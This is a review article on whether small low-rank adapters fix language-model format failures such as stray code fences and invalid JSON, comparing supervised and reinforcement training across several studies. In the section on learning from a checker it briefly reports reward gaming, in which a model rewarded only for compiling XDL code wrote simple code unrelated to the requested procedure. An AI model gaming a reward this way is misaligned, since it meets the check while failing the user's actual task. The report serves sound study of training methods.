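# Whether fine-tuning with small low-rank adapters can reliably fix format-following failures in language models

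## Format failures, low-rank adapters and a typical round of training

A format failure is a language model output that breaks a stated constraint on its form, whether or not its content is right. Suppose a program prompts a model to add 17 and 25 and reply in JSON, a plain-text format that stores values under named fields. The model writes `{"reasoning": "17 + 25 = 42", "answer": 42}`, which has the right sum, but it also puts three backticks and the word "json" on the line above and three more backticks on the line below. These two lines form a fence, which marks a block of code in markdown, the notation that chat windows use for headings, lists and code. A chat window displays the fenced object in a box, but the program's JSON parser stops with an error at the first backtick because a JSON object must start with an opening brace.

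A common remedy that needs little compute is to train a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of additional weights, on a few hundred or a few thousand correctly formatted examples. Researchers disagree about how reliably this works, partly because their studies differ in what they counted as a failure and what they trained.

Small models often wrap their output in unwanted code fences. *Less Is More* (2026), which describes running small language models in a mobile application, reports fences in most of the early calls, and still in about 20 to 30% of calls after "No markdown, no code fences" was added to the prompt. The models also translated field names along with the text, so the program looked for "word" and found "palabra". The paper attributes the fences to training data, where code very often appears inside them, and small models reproduce the pattern. Software built on larger models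 is also vulnerable to fence errors, because agent systems parse model output to decide on their next action and search tools extract code blocks from it. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of 4,179 prompts, found that broken fence boundaries were widespread across nine models. In one typical case, the model wraps a whole tutorial in a fence, including code examples that have their own fences, and the first inner fence closes the outer one.

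Format failures are harder to notice when testing a model, because a strict scoring program records a failed parse as a wrong answer. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that solved 88.4% of a set of school arithmetic problems but scored zero because it wrapped every reply in a code fence. A tester who sees only the score will conclude that the model can't do arithmetic.

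### Kinds of constraint

Format constraints differ in what a program must check. Most constraints in the literature concern the output's structure, its surface features, where the answer appears, or the reasoning before the answer.

Structure covers how the parts of an output fit together: valid JSON, every required field present, tags that open and close in the right order, code that compiles. One stray bracket can make the whole output useless. In *REFF*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2024) assembled a benchmark of ten tasks, each with its own checker. One task, checked by a compiler, is to write programs in XDL, a language for describing chemical procedures to laboratory robots. It was among the hardest for the models they tested.

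Surface constraints concern case, length, punctuation and word choice. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard collection, IFEval, which has 541 prompts built around 25 types of instruction that a short program can verify. These include writing only in capital letters, writing at least a given number of words, avoiding commas or certain words, and ending with an exact phrase. Only one of the 25 types concerns JSON. Collections like this consist mostly of surface and content constraints. *Verifiable Format Control for Large Language Model Generations* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) pairs roughly 60 constraints with Python checkers, and 34.3% of them restrict content, 28.4% restrict word count and 7.5% restrict structure. An average score over such a collection is therefore weak evidence about whether a model will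 produce JSON that parses.

A placement constraint specifies where the final answer must appear. Mathematics benchmarks often require it inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a frame. An answer extractor, a program that finds the final answer in a model's text for scoring, then looks for the box. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives the example of a multiple-choice question about a runner's speed. One model ended its reply with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." and another, trained from the first, ended with the letter B in a box. Both were right, but an extractor that reads only boxes misses the first answer. Public extractors also look in different places. Two that Lyu ran read only the last box, and another looks for a line of the form "Answer: X".

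Constraints can also apply to the reasoning trace, the text that a reasoning model writes before its final answer, usually between special tags. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested six open reasoning models on six types of instruction, including a required language, a word limit, a closing disclaimer and JSON formatting. The models answered the same questions with the instruction applied either to the trace or to the main response. On average, they complied in 57.3% of main responses and 15.6% of traces. No trace from any model complied with the instructions to use JSON or capital letters. The failures in the traces matter to anyone who wants to check the reasoning automatically or cap its cost, but they don't affect a program that reads only the final answer.

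### Three scores

Format compliance is the share of outputs that a checker program accepts as meeting the constraint. Task accuracy is the share of outputs whose answer is right, however the model wrote it. Output accuracy, a term from Galeone and colleagues, is the share of outputs that are both right and in the required format. An invented set of 100 outputs shows how the three relate:

| | Answer right | Answer wrong | Total |
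|---|---|---|---|
| Checker accepts | 62 | 8 | 70 |
| Checker rejects | 23 | 7 | 30 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Format compliance is 70%, task accuracy is 85% and output accuracy is 62%. Multiplying the first two percentages gives 59.5% rather than the output accuracy, because right answers and accepted formats may tend to occur together or apart. The multiplication works only for a single output, where each factor is either 0 or 1.

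A pure format fix can rescue only the 23 outputs that are right but rejected, so output accuracy cannot rise above 85% if the answers stay the same. Suppose training repairs every format but also turns ten right answers into wrong ones. Compliance rises to 100% and output accuracy rises from 62% to 75%, which both look like success. The loss is visible only in task accuracy, which falls from 85% to 75%. A study that reports only one score can therefore be misleading. Measuring task accuracy takes extra work because the scorer needs a second, more lenient way to read answers from text that the format checker has rejected.

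Compliance also depends on how the checker treats borderline cases. IFEval has a strict mode and a loose one. In loose mode, the checker also tries the reply with markdown asterisks removed, with the first line removed (to skip openers such as "Sure, here it is:"), with the last line removed, and with every combination of these, and accepts the reply if any version passes. This correctly accepts some replies that strict mode rejects, but it wrongly accepts others, for instance when cutting a line brings an overlong text under its word limit. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one. Studies also differ on whether JSON may be wrapped in markdown backticks. Kwon and colleagues' instruction allows it, so an output that crashes one program can count as fully compliant in another study.

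### What a low-rank adapter changes

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Supervised fine-tuning takes a finished model and trains it to reproduce example outputs token by token. For a prompt $x$ and an example output $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training lowers the loss

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

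where $y_{<t}$ stands for the output tokens before position $t$. If the model gives the opening brace a probability of only 0.05 as its first token, because it would rather open a fence, that position adds 3.0 to the loss. Once the probability has risen to 0.95, it adds 0.05. The training program works out how a small change in each weight would alter the loss and then shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers it.

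Every token of the example has the same weight in this sum. In a 200-token reply, two or three tokens determine whether there is a fence, and the rest contain the reasoning and the answer. Training on formatted examples therefore also trains the model on their content, whether or not the developer intends it.

Full fine-tuning lets all of the model's weights move. It is expensive: Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, cite a rule of thumb of 16 gigabytes of graphics memory per billion parameters, or 128 gigabytes for a model of 8 billion. LoRA, which they call the standard approach to fine-tuning large models, goes back to Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. Their idea was to leave each large weight matrix $W$ as it is and to learn only a correction to it, built from two much smaller matrices:

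$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

If $W$ is a $d \times k$ matrix, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where $r$ is the rank. The layer multiplies its input by the frozen $W$ as before. It also multiplies the input by $A$, which reduces it to $r$ numbers, and then by $B$, which expands those to $d$ numbers. The layer adds the two results. The constant $\alpha$ sets how strongly the correction counts, and dividing it by $r$ lets a developer change the rank without searching for a new learning rate each time.

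An adapter saves parameters because $B$ and $A$ are much smaller than the matrix they modify. A 4096 by 4096 matrix holds 16,777,216 parameters. At rank 16, $B$ and $A$ hold 4096 × 16 parameters each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.78% of the full matrix. In general, an adapter of rank $r$ on a $d × k$ matrix has $r(d + k)$ parameters, so rank 64 would take four times as many, about 3.1%. A model with 32 layers and rank-16 adapters on two such matrices per layer would train 8.4 million parameters, which fit in a file of about 17 megabytes at two bytes each. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues used rank 4 to cut the file needed for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

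The drawback of a low rank is that it limits the possible corrections. With rank 16, every change to the layer's output is a mixture of the same 16 directions. Hu and colleagues conjectured that adapting a model to a task needs few directions, but the number needed for a particular format has to be found by experiment.

Before training, $A$ holds random numbers and $B$ holds only zeros. Their product $BA$ is therefore zero, and the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original. (If both matrices started at zero, neither would change during training, since the gradient for each one contains the other as a factor.) The developer also chooses which matrices receive an adapter. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, while Schulman (2025), in *LoRA Without Regret*, got better results with adapters on all the weight matrices.

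### One round of training

Training begins with examples, which a developer can write by hand, take from a stronger model, or make by editing the model's own replies. For the fence problem, this last option means deleting only two lines. Wang and colleagues automated the selection by sampling four replies from the model to each instruction, running the Python checker on each reply and keeping those that passed. For instructions that were hard for the model, it helped to include one of its own failed replies in the prompt. Examples taken from the model itself are already close in content to what it would have written, so less of the loss comes from anything besides the format.

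Next, the chat template turns each example conversation into a single string, with markers for who is speaking and where each turn ends. Training libraries do this automatically, but mistakes are possible. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used open-source training tool, warns that the end-of-text marker must match the template for replies to stop where they should. A mismatch can itself cause a format failure, because extra text after the closing brace breaks the parser, just as an opening code fence does.

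The developer then restricts the loss to the response. The model still conditions on the prompt tokens, but they do not contribute to the loss, so the model is not trained to write users' questions. Hugging Face's tool does this by default when each example has a separate prompt and completion, but the developer has to turn it on for examples stored as whole conversations.

Training is short and changes only $A$ and $B$. With 1,000 examples in batches of 16, three passes through the data take about 190 updates. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is usually higher for adapters than for full fine-tuning. Hugging Face suggests about 0.0001 for adapters.

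A finished adapter can be merged into the model or attached to it. Merging computes $W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ once and stores the result in place of $W$, so the model runs exactly as fast as before. Attaching keeps the adapter in a separate file and leaves the model unchanged. Hugging Face's *LoRA*, the manual for the adapter library, notes that attached adapters can slow the model down, but they are easy to exchange, and Schulman points out that one server can hold many of them in memory and use them side by side. For a format fix, an operator can use an attached adapter only for requests that need JSON and leave ordinary conversation to the original model, whereas a merged adapter affects every request.

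Finally, the developer tests the original and adapted models on prompts that were not among the training examples and computes all three scores for both. New questions in the trained format show whether the adapter learned that format, but not how the model handles a held-out constraint, which is a kind of format instruction absent from the training examples.

### Learning from examples and learning from a checker

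Supervised fine-tuning requires example outputs, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards requires only a program that can accept or reject an output. The model writes replies, the program scores them, and training makes the accepted ones more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Either method can train all the weights or only an adapter. Yao and colleagues used both methods to train rank-16 adapters on Llama 3 8B. For reinforcement learning, the reward was +1 when the format checker accepted a reply and −1 when it did not, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

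Supervised fine-tuning gives the model a target for every token, while reinforcement learning gives it a single number as the reward for a whole reply. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing Schulman's experiments, therefore uses adapters of rank 256 for supervised fine-tuning and rank 1 for reinforcement learning, in which the model writes eight replies to each prompt. Those settings come from large reasoning and mathematics datasets, and a developer with 500 JSON examples has no particular reason to copy them.

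A reward also doesn't constrain what it doesn't measure. When Yao and colleagues trained an adapter on the XDL task alone, the share of programs that compiled rose from 13.3% to 52.6%. But in an example they print, the model wrote short, simple code that compiled and had nothing to do with the procedure in the prompt. The obvious protection is to add a second reward for the answer, and Hugging Face provides one ready-made function that compares the answer with a reference solution and another that checks the format. This works only where a program can judge the answer, which is easy for sums and hard for chemical procedures.

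Many published methods mix the two approaches. Wang and colleagues used a checker to select replies, ran supervised training on them, and then added a stage of preference training, which takes an accepted and a rejected reply to the same instruction and raises the probability of the first relative to the second. Mixing is also practical because a model can't learn from a format reward until at least some of its replies pass. A model that fences a quarter of its replies produces plenty of passes and failures to learn from, but one that fences all of them gets a reward of −1 every time and needs a better prompt or some supervised examples first.

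## Three answers to the question and the reasons for each

Researchers and developers give three main answers on whether a small adapter can fix format failures. The selection view is that it can, because the model can already produce the format and training only has to select it. The template view is that the adapter learns one fixed pattern instead of the ability to follow format instructions, so it fails when the request changes. The enforcement view is that training only makes a format more probable, so anyone who can't tolerate failures should enforce the format with a program outside the model. Most of the evidence comes from studies that trained all of a model's weights or none of them, so we can only infer how it applies to small adapters.

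### The selection view

The argument starts from pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of an enormous collection of text. That text contains a lot of JSON, tables and code, so the model can already write them. Later training mostly changes which of these formats it uses. Choosing among known formats takes little information, so a small adapter has room for it.

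The fence problem fits this description well, since the model has written a valid object and got only the two lines around it wrong. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, use the term "accessible support" for the behaviors that a model can practically produce within a limited budget of sampling and training. They place many forms of format control inside it, though theirs is a position paper and they ran no experiment on the point. For reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the original model, they show how ideal training would change the odds between two kinds of reply, $a$ and $b$:

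$$\log\frac{q(a)}{q(b)} = \log\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)} + \frac{R(a)-R(b)}{\beta}$$

Here $p_0$ is the original probability, $q$ the probability after training, $R$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model opens with a brace 5% of the time and with a fence 95% of the time, and the checker gives +1 for the brace and −1 for the fence. The first term is −2.9. If $\beta$ is 0.2, the second term is +10, which raises the brace's probability to 99.9%, so training can make a rare format the usual one without teaching the model anything new.

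The best-known version of this idea is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*. It holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment, the later training that makes it an assistant, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment. The team ran ordinary supervised fine-tuning on a 65-billion-parameter model with 1,000 carefully chosen examples, and human judges rated its replies at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons.

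A side experiment in the same paper deals more directly with format failures. The model could not consistently follow requests that specified the structure of the answer, so the team added six training examples with such constraints, including a product page with three named parts. The new model could then write a marketing plan under five prescribed headings, although its training data contained no marketing plans. The result is suggestive, but the team tried only a few questions and reported no compliance score.

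Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, brought out instruction following without training any weights. They took the base version of Llama 2 7B, which has had only pretraining and rarely gives a usable answer, and adjusted its next-token probabilities with three handwritten rules:

- The end-of-text marker becomes more likely as the reply gets longer.
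- Fifteen particular tokens get a fixed change in probability at every step. Several of them are words with which the base model tends to refuse, such as "I" and "should".
- Every token that already occurs in the reply becomes less likely.

Each rule adds a score $s$ to a token, which multiplies its odds by $e^s$. A token that the reply already contains gets −1.5, which cuts its odds to about 22% of what they were. The end marker's score rises to 15 over the first 250 tokens, at which point it multiplies the marker's odds by about 3.3 million. An automated judge compared the replies with those of the same model after full fine-tuning on the LIMA examples. It preferred the rule-adjusted replies 24.4% of the time, compared with 2.4% for the unadjusted base model, where 50% would mean equal quality. Removing any one rule lowered this rate to between 10.4% and 16.3%.

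In his post about the work, Hewitt calls this a constructive proof that some simple operations can yield instruction following, and adds that fine-tuning probably doesn't learn these particular rules. The judge also scored general quality, not format compliance, and the penalty on repeated tokens would work against JSON, which has to repeat quotation marks and colons. So the experiment supports the premise that the ability is already in the model, but it doesn't show that an adapter will reliably select a given format.

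### Critics of the hypothesis and its restatement

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, split the hypothesis into three claims: that knowledge comes entirely from pretraining, that later training is largely about style, and that a few examples are enough to get the full benefit of that training. They fully fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on growing sets of examples and used GPT-4o to sort the wrong answers by type of error. On school mathematics and on questions that require combining several facts, format errors leveled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the sets grew into the thousands. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a model with 1 billion parameters. Examples that showed only the form were enough to teach it, and reinforcement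 learning then improved the reasoning.

These results count against the hypothesis as an account of everything later training does, but they support the selection view, which needs only the hypothesis's claim about form. However, the improvement in formatting leveled off for a single layout used in every example. On IFEval, where the constraints differ from prompt to prompt, Raghavendra and colleagues found that scores kept rising with more data, though less regularly than in mathematics.

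*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) defines superficial knowledge as whatever a base model gains when only its last layer changes, which is the layer that turns internal values into token scores. Models changed this way still fell short of the fully aligned model, particularly on mathematics and on questions that test truthfulness.

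Critics could reach such different verdicts partly because the original hypothesis never defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "subdistribution of formats". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced these terms with a length in bits. In their definition, a task $T$ consists of a distribution of inputs and a function that scores outputs. Its complexity at performance level $\delta$, given a model with weights $\theta$, is the length of the shortest program that reaches that level with the model's help:

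$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

The hypothesis is then that many useful tasks need a very long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it. The team plotted performance against program length rather than setting a cutoff for "short".

Nobody can compute the minimum program length, so the researchers built working programs, whose lengths are upper bounds on it. Some programs contained a compressed prompt, some a compressed set of training examples with the code to fine-tune on them, and some the finished weights of a low-rank adapter, at 16 bits per parameter. Standard software libraries didn't count toward the length. For the open model Olmo3 32B, a program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, reached 72.2% on school mathematics, where the base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 151 kilobytes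 reached 78.4%. Prompts gave the best results at the shortest lengths, small training sets at intermediate lengths, and adapters only at the longest.

One of the tasks was IFEval, so the results are directly relevant to format failures. The pretrained Olmo3 7B needed about 25 million bits, or 3 megabytes, to reach its best score. The rank-16 adapter described earlier has 8.4 million parameters, which take up about 134 million bits, so by this measure it has more than enough capacity.

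But the result is less encouraging than it sounds. The length covers the finished adapter and not the 37,000 training examples that went into it, so a small file doesn't imply a small dataset. The best score was 68.5%, which leaves nearly a third of the checks failing. And for models that had already gone through post-training, which are the ones most developers start from, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits had hardly any effect. Any adapter is far longer than that, so adapters apparently added little to these models' IFEval scores. (Their post-training had included similar data, which may be why.)

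Vergara-Browne and colleagues also answer the critics. They argue that slow progress toward very high scores doesn't count against the hypothesis once the definition includes the performance level, since the last few points may need a longer program. They also found that training only the last layer gave neither short programs nor high accuracy, and they see no reason to define superficial knowledge by that test. Both replies seem right, but they defend only the restated hypothesis, which is that a short program exists. A developer with 500 examples needs to know whether training will find that program.

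### The template view

Wang, Zhou and Ding (2026) take this view in *FMBench*, a benchmark for markdown formatting. Surveying earlier work, they write that fine-tuning for a format often overfits to surface regularities, such as a fixed order of fields or particular punctuation, and that compliance drops when the format or the instruction varies slightly.

Suppose every training prompt asks for a JSON object with a field named "answer". The model can lower the training loss either by copying the field name from the prompt or by writing "answer" every time. Both fit the examples equally well, so the data doesn't favor reading the instruction, and always writing "answer" is arguably simpler to learn.

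There is evidence that models quickly pick up format habits from fine-tuning. In *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model on a task with the answers "True" and "False". After 300 updates, 90% of its replies to trivia questions were "True" or "False". They call this format specialization. *ALERT* (2022), a study of adapting language models to reasoning tasks, also found that fine-tuned models became biased toward the trained template and worse at adapting to others. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) report that the effect often appears early in training and may leave the model's deeper knowledge intact.

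Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested whether the model ignores the instruction. They used supervised fine-tuning, apparently of all the weights, to teach a Qwen model a box-pushing puzzle with the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". The model succeeded 98% of the time with these names, but never when the prompt renamed the moves. When the prompt gave new names but the game accepted only the old ones, the model succeeded 93% of the time, so it could still play but was ignoring the new names. Training with random names for the moves raised success with unfamiliar names to between 84% and 92%.

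That last result limits the template view, because if varied examples fix the problem, the fault lies in the narrow data rather than in fine-tuning itself. A defender of the template view can reply that the usual inexpensive fix, a few hundred examples of one schema, is this kind of narrow data. A low rank doesn't obviously prevent the problem either, because if a model needs little information to select a format, it also needs little to get stuck on one.

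The habit can also fail to carry over to new kinds of requests. Hewitt and colleagues fully fine-tuned models on mathematics problems alone and found that they used the trained style mainly when a request resembled those problems. When asked for a recipe, the models mostly wrote a normal one. For a developer who wants JSON on every request, this would also be a format failure.

### The enforcement view

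A model computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The exponential of a finite number is never zero, so training can make a wrong token very unlikely but can't rule it out.

Small probabilities of error add up over a long output. If each token of a 200-token reply has a 99.99% chance of keeping to the format, the whole reply has a 98% chance. A job that needs 20 such independent replies has only a 67% chance of finishing without a format failure. Even the LIMA paper, the main source for the selection view, says that "an unlucky sample during decoding" can often lead to a weak response.

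This argument is weaker for programs that always take the most probable token, because a wrong token with a probability of 0.01% never appears in their output. For these programs, the enforcement view has to rest on unfamiliar inputs. On a prompt unlike the training examples, the wrong token may be the most probable, and no finite test can rule that out, so the developer still has no guarantee.

Code outside the weights can enforce the required format. It can delete a code fence, reject an invalid reply and ask again, or use constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the schema. In *OpenAI*, a note on the company's 2024 release of such a feature, the developer Simon Willison recalls that its earlier JSON modes usually worked, "but there was always a chance that something could go wrong". OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* reports that a new model with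 the feature matched complex schemas in 100% of its tests, against less than 40% for an older model. The gap doesn't isolate the effect of constrained decoding, because the models differ and OpenAI had also trained the new one to understand schemas. In its current documentation, *Structured Outputs*, the company promises that replies will always adhere to the supplied schema.

The guarantee covers only what a grammar can express. A valid JSON object can contain a wrong answer, and as Wang, Zhou and Ding point out, a markdown document can follow every syntactic rule and still be badly organized. The enforcement view is strongest for JSON and similar formats, where a failure is output that a parser rejects.

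### Where the views agree and where they part

All three views can be right about the same adapter. Compliance might rise from 70% to 99% on the requests the adapter was trained for but drop to 40% when someone renames a field, and a validator would still be needed to catch the last 1%. OpenAI combined training with enforcement, which makes sense because a model that already tends to follow the schema gives the decoder less to block.

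The argument from information can't settle the dispute between selection and template either. Given a pretrained model, "always write this schema" and "write whatever schema the prompt asks for" may both be short programs. Which one an adapter learns probably depends on its training examples. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) similarly found that whether supervised fine-tuning on long reasoning traces generalized depended on the data, the model and the length of training. Performance outside the trained tasks first fell and later rose above its starting level, so a test at an early checkpoint would have recorded a failure.

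The real disagreements are about what happens under particular conditions, and experiments can answer them:

- On new questions in the trained format, how many examples does an adapter need before compliance levels off, and how close to 100% does it get? The selection view implies an early plateau near the top.
- Does an adapter trained on one schema still comply when the prompt renames a field or changes the order? If not, does the same number of examples with varied schemas fix the problem?
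- Does task accuracy stay the same while compliance rises? It should if training only selects a format.
- Does the adapted model still write ordinary prose when nobody asks for JSON? A learned template could show up there as well.
- With constrained decoding switched on, does the adapter still raise output accuracy? If it doesn't, enforcement alone is enough.
- How many format failures remain over tens of thousands of calls, and does the number change when the developer repeats the training with another seed?

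## Whether a small adapter can learn the format it is trained on

When every output must follow the same simple format, a small adapter usually raises compliance on new questions to 97–100%. Results are more mixed when the required format varies from request to request or depends on what the model has already written. In those cases, the training method seems to matter more than adapter size.

### Fixed formats

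Jullien, Valentino and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Clinical Reasoning in Language Models*, trained 20 adapters to judge statements about clinical trials. The model reads a section of a trial report and a statement about it, and must finish with the label "entailment" if the report supports the statement or "contradiction" if it doesn't. An output is valid if it gives exactly one of these labels in the right form. The team used four models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters and five prompts, and trained a rank-8 adapter on 500 examples for each pairing of model and prompt. GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples, and the team kept only those that reached the right label.

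One prompt asks for the label alone, and the other four ask for different kinds of reasoning before it. These are the percentages of valid outputs before and after training:

| Prompt | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B | DeepSeek-R1 distilled 1.5B | Phi-4-mini 3.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 96.2 → 100 | 99.0 → 94.4 | 97.8 → 97.2 | 100 → 99.8 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 98.0 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 95.4 → 100 | 99.4 → 99.8 |
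| Translation into symbolic logic | 80.8 → 97.8 | 88.4 → 99.2 | 75.4 → 98.0 | 77.6 → 99.6 |
| Thoughts, actions and observations | 98.0 → 100 | 100 → 99.8 | 89.4 → 99.6 | 97.6 → 99.8 |
| Draft, critique and revision | 99.6 → 99.8 | 100 → 99.8 | 70.6 → 99.2 | 99.4 → 100 |

According to the abstract, LoRA raises validity above 97%, which holds for 19 of the 20 adapters. The exception is Qwen with the label-only prompt, where validity fell from an already high 99.0% to 94.4%, or about 23 more invalid replies on a test set of about 500 questions. The training examples for that prompt contain only a label, so they provide very little to learn from, but the other three models trained on the same kind of examples without a comparable drop.

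The adapters helped most with the symbolic-logic prompt, which asks for four stages of work. Its average validity, the lowest of any prompt before training, rose from 81% to 99%. Some of the untrained models' failures were incomplete replies, so the models probably learned to finish their replies as well as to write the label correctly.

The team also ran the adapters on 400 questions from each of two other clinical datasets, with the same prompts and labels. The paper's text reports 100% validity on one dataset and at least 94.5% on the other, but its tables show lower figures. Validity was below 97% in 7 of the 32 combinations of model, prompt and dataset, and the lowest figure was 90.2%. When Phi-4-mini matched patients to trials with the symbolic-logic prompt, validity was 98.0% without the adapter and 90.7% with it. Developers should therefore expect somewhat lower compliance on inputs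 that differ from the training examples, even if the format stays the same.

*FinVector-Market-4B* (Khaybullina, 2026) tested JSON, a harder format than a one-word label. It trained a rank-16 adapter for Qwen3.5 4B on 17,489 examples covering eight kinds of financial task, each with its own schema. One pass through the examples took about 32 minutes on a single H100 GPU. The scoring program trimmed whitespace around the output but did not remove code fences or repair errors.

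The adapter raised the share of valid JSON from 0% to 100% on 600 test examples whose prompts omitted the schema. This overstates its contribution, because nothing in the prompt told the untrained model which format to use, and 280 of its replies reached the length limit. When the prompt included the schema, the untrained model produced valid JSON 91.3% of the time (52 failures) and the adapted model 99.8% (1 failure). Including the schema could therefore produce most of the gain without an adapter, and the adapter removed nearly all of the remaining failures. The test examples came from the same sources and generators as the training examples, and there was only one training run.

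Even very small models can learn to write a fixed JSON object. *How Small Can You Go?* (2026) describes models of 270 million to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned with rank-8 adapters to extract merchant details from bank transactions into ten fields. It reports that the models still wrote well-formed JSON after training with a prompt that listed the fields but left out the schema.

A model that learns the format may still get the content wrong. In *LoRA Fine-Tuned Models for Control Systems Course Q&A* (2026), the adapted models reliably followed the course's answer template, but a derivation that looked complete could still contain an algebra error.

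Neither the clinical study nor Khaybullina's varied the number of training examples, so neither shows where compliance levels off. Raghavendra and colleagues' figure of about 100 examples comes from full fine-tuning. For adapters, the clinical results suggest only that 500 examples are usually enough for a simple label.

### Formats that vary or need counting

Yao and colleagues trained rank-16 adapters for Llama 3 8B on two tasks that make quite different demands. In name tagging, the model puts tags around the people, places and organizations in a sentence. It must close every tag and leave the sentence unchanged. In captioning, it inserts break markers into a transcript so that no line has more than 42 characters and no caption more than two lines. The training set had up to 4,000 examples from each task, and these were the resulting rates of format compliance:

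| Training | Name tagging | Captions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 21.6% |
| Supervised | 99.0% | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Supervised, then reinforcement | 99.2% | 75.5% |

Supervised training was nearly sufficient for the tags but not for the captions. The prompt states the 42-character limit, but a model that reads and writes tokens has no direct access to the number of characters in a line. From examples of a subtitler's line breaks, the model learned to put breaks in natural places, and its agreement with the reference breaks rose from 47.3 to 63.6 on a scale of 0 to 100, but it did not learn to count characters.

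The format reward had the opposite effect. Nearly every caption passed, but agreement with the reference breaks fell to 40.9. The model may have stayed under the length limit by breaking lines early and often, which would explain both results, but this is a guess. Supervised training followed by reinforcement kept most of the improvement in break placement, with agreement at 61.6, but about a quarter of the captions still violated the rules.

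The comparison is not quite even because reinforcement learning got more training than the supervised method. Three supervised passes over 8,000 examples in batches of 256 make about 94 updates. Reinforcement learning used batches of 32, so three passes over the same number of prompts make about 750 batches. It also took roughly 50 hours on one GPU, compared with about 4 for the supervised run. Longer supervised training might have raised the caption result above 38.2%.

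One adapter can learn several formats at once. In another experiment, Yao and colleagues trained a single adapter on four tasks by rewarding correct form, using the test prompts themselves but no reference answers. Compliance reached 99.7% for name tagging, 100% for captions and 97.2% for translations that had to use prescribed technical terms. On the fourth task, writing programs in the laboratory language XDL, compliance rose only from 13.3% to 14.8%. Yao and colleagues attribute this to too little variety in the accepted outputs available to reward, which more capacity would not fix.

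In *Verifiable Format Control*, the model has to follow constraints that change from prompt to prompt. Wang and colleagues trained rank-64 adapters on prompts with one, two and three constraints, with 10,000 training prompts for each level. They tested on 7,000 prompts per level from the same collection of about 60 constraints, so this is still a test of trained formats. An output passed only if it met every constraint in its prompt:

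| Model | One constraint | Two constraints | Three constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 52.2% → 61.9% | 22.8% → 32.7% | 9.5% → 16.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.9% → 57.6% | 22.0% → 27.7% | 9.3% → 13.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.4% → 85.6% | 31.9% → 59.7% | 15.8% → 38.4% |

The adapted Llama 3 did better than GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 76.3% with one constraint and 35.3% with three, but it scored far below the 97 to 100% that adapters reach on fixed formats. If it met each of three constraints independently 85.6% of the time, it would meet all three about 63% of the time, but it did so only 38.4% of the time. Some of the shortfall may come from the test, which combines questions and constraints at random. Human raters found more conflict among them as the number of constraints grew, so a perfect score may be impossible.

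The training method made a large difference here too. After the first round on single constraints, supervised training alone had raised Llama 3 from about 60% to 61%, and preference training alone had raised it to 63%. Supervised training followed by preference training raised it to 78%. Supervised training alone probably added little because the examples were the model's own accepted replies, so imitating them mostly reinforced what it already did. A preference pair also includes a rejected reply, so it gives more information about what the checker accepts.

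### How much capacity a format needs

An adapter may fail to learn a format because its rank is too low or because the training was unsuitable. Schulman's experiments at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab help distinguish these causes. They compared adapters of ranks 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using one dataset for instruction following and another for reasoning. For each rank, Schulman tried a range of learning rates and took the result with the lowest log loss, which is the average penalty per token of the example outputs.

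The loss fell along nearly the same curve with full fine-tuning and with high-rank adapters. Lower-rank adapters followed this curve at first and then fell behind, apparently because they ran out of capacity, and this happened sooner at lower ranks. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. A few hundred examples of one JSON schema contain much less to learn than these datasets, so an adapter of rank 8 or 16 should have plenty of capacity.

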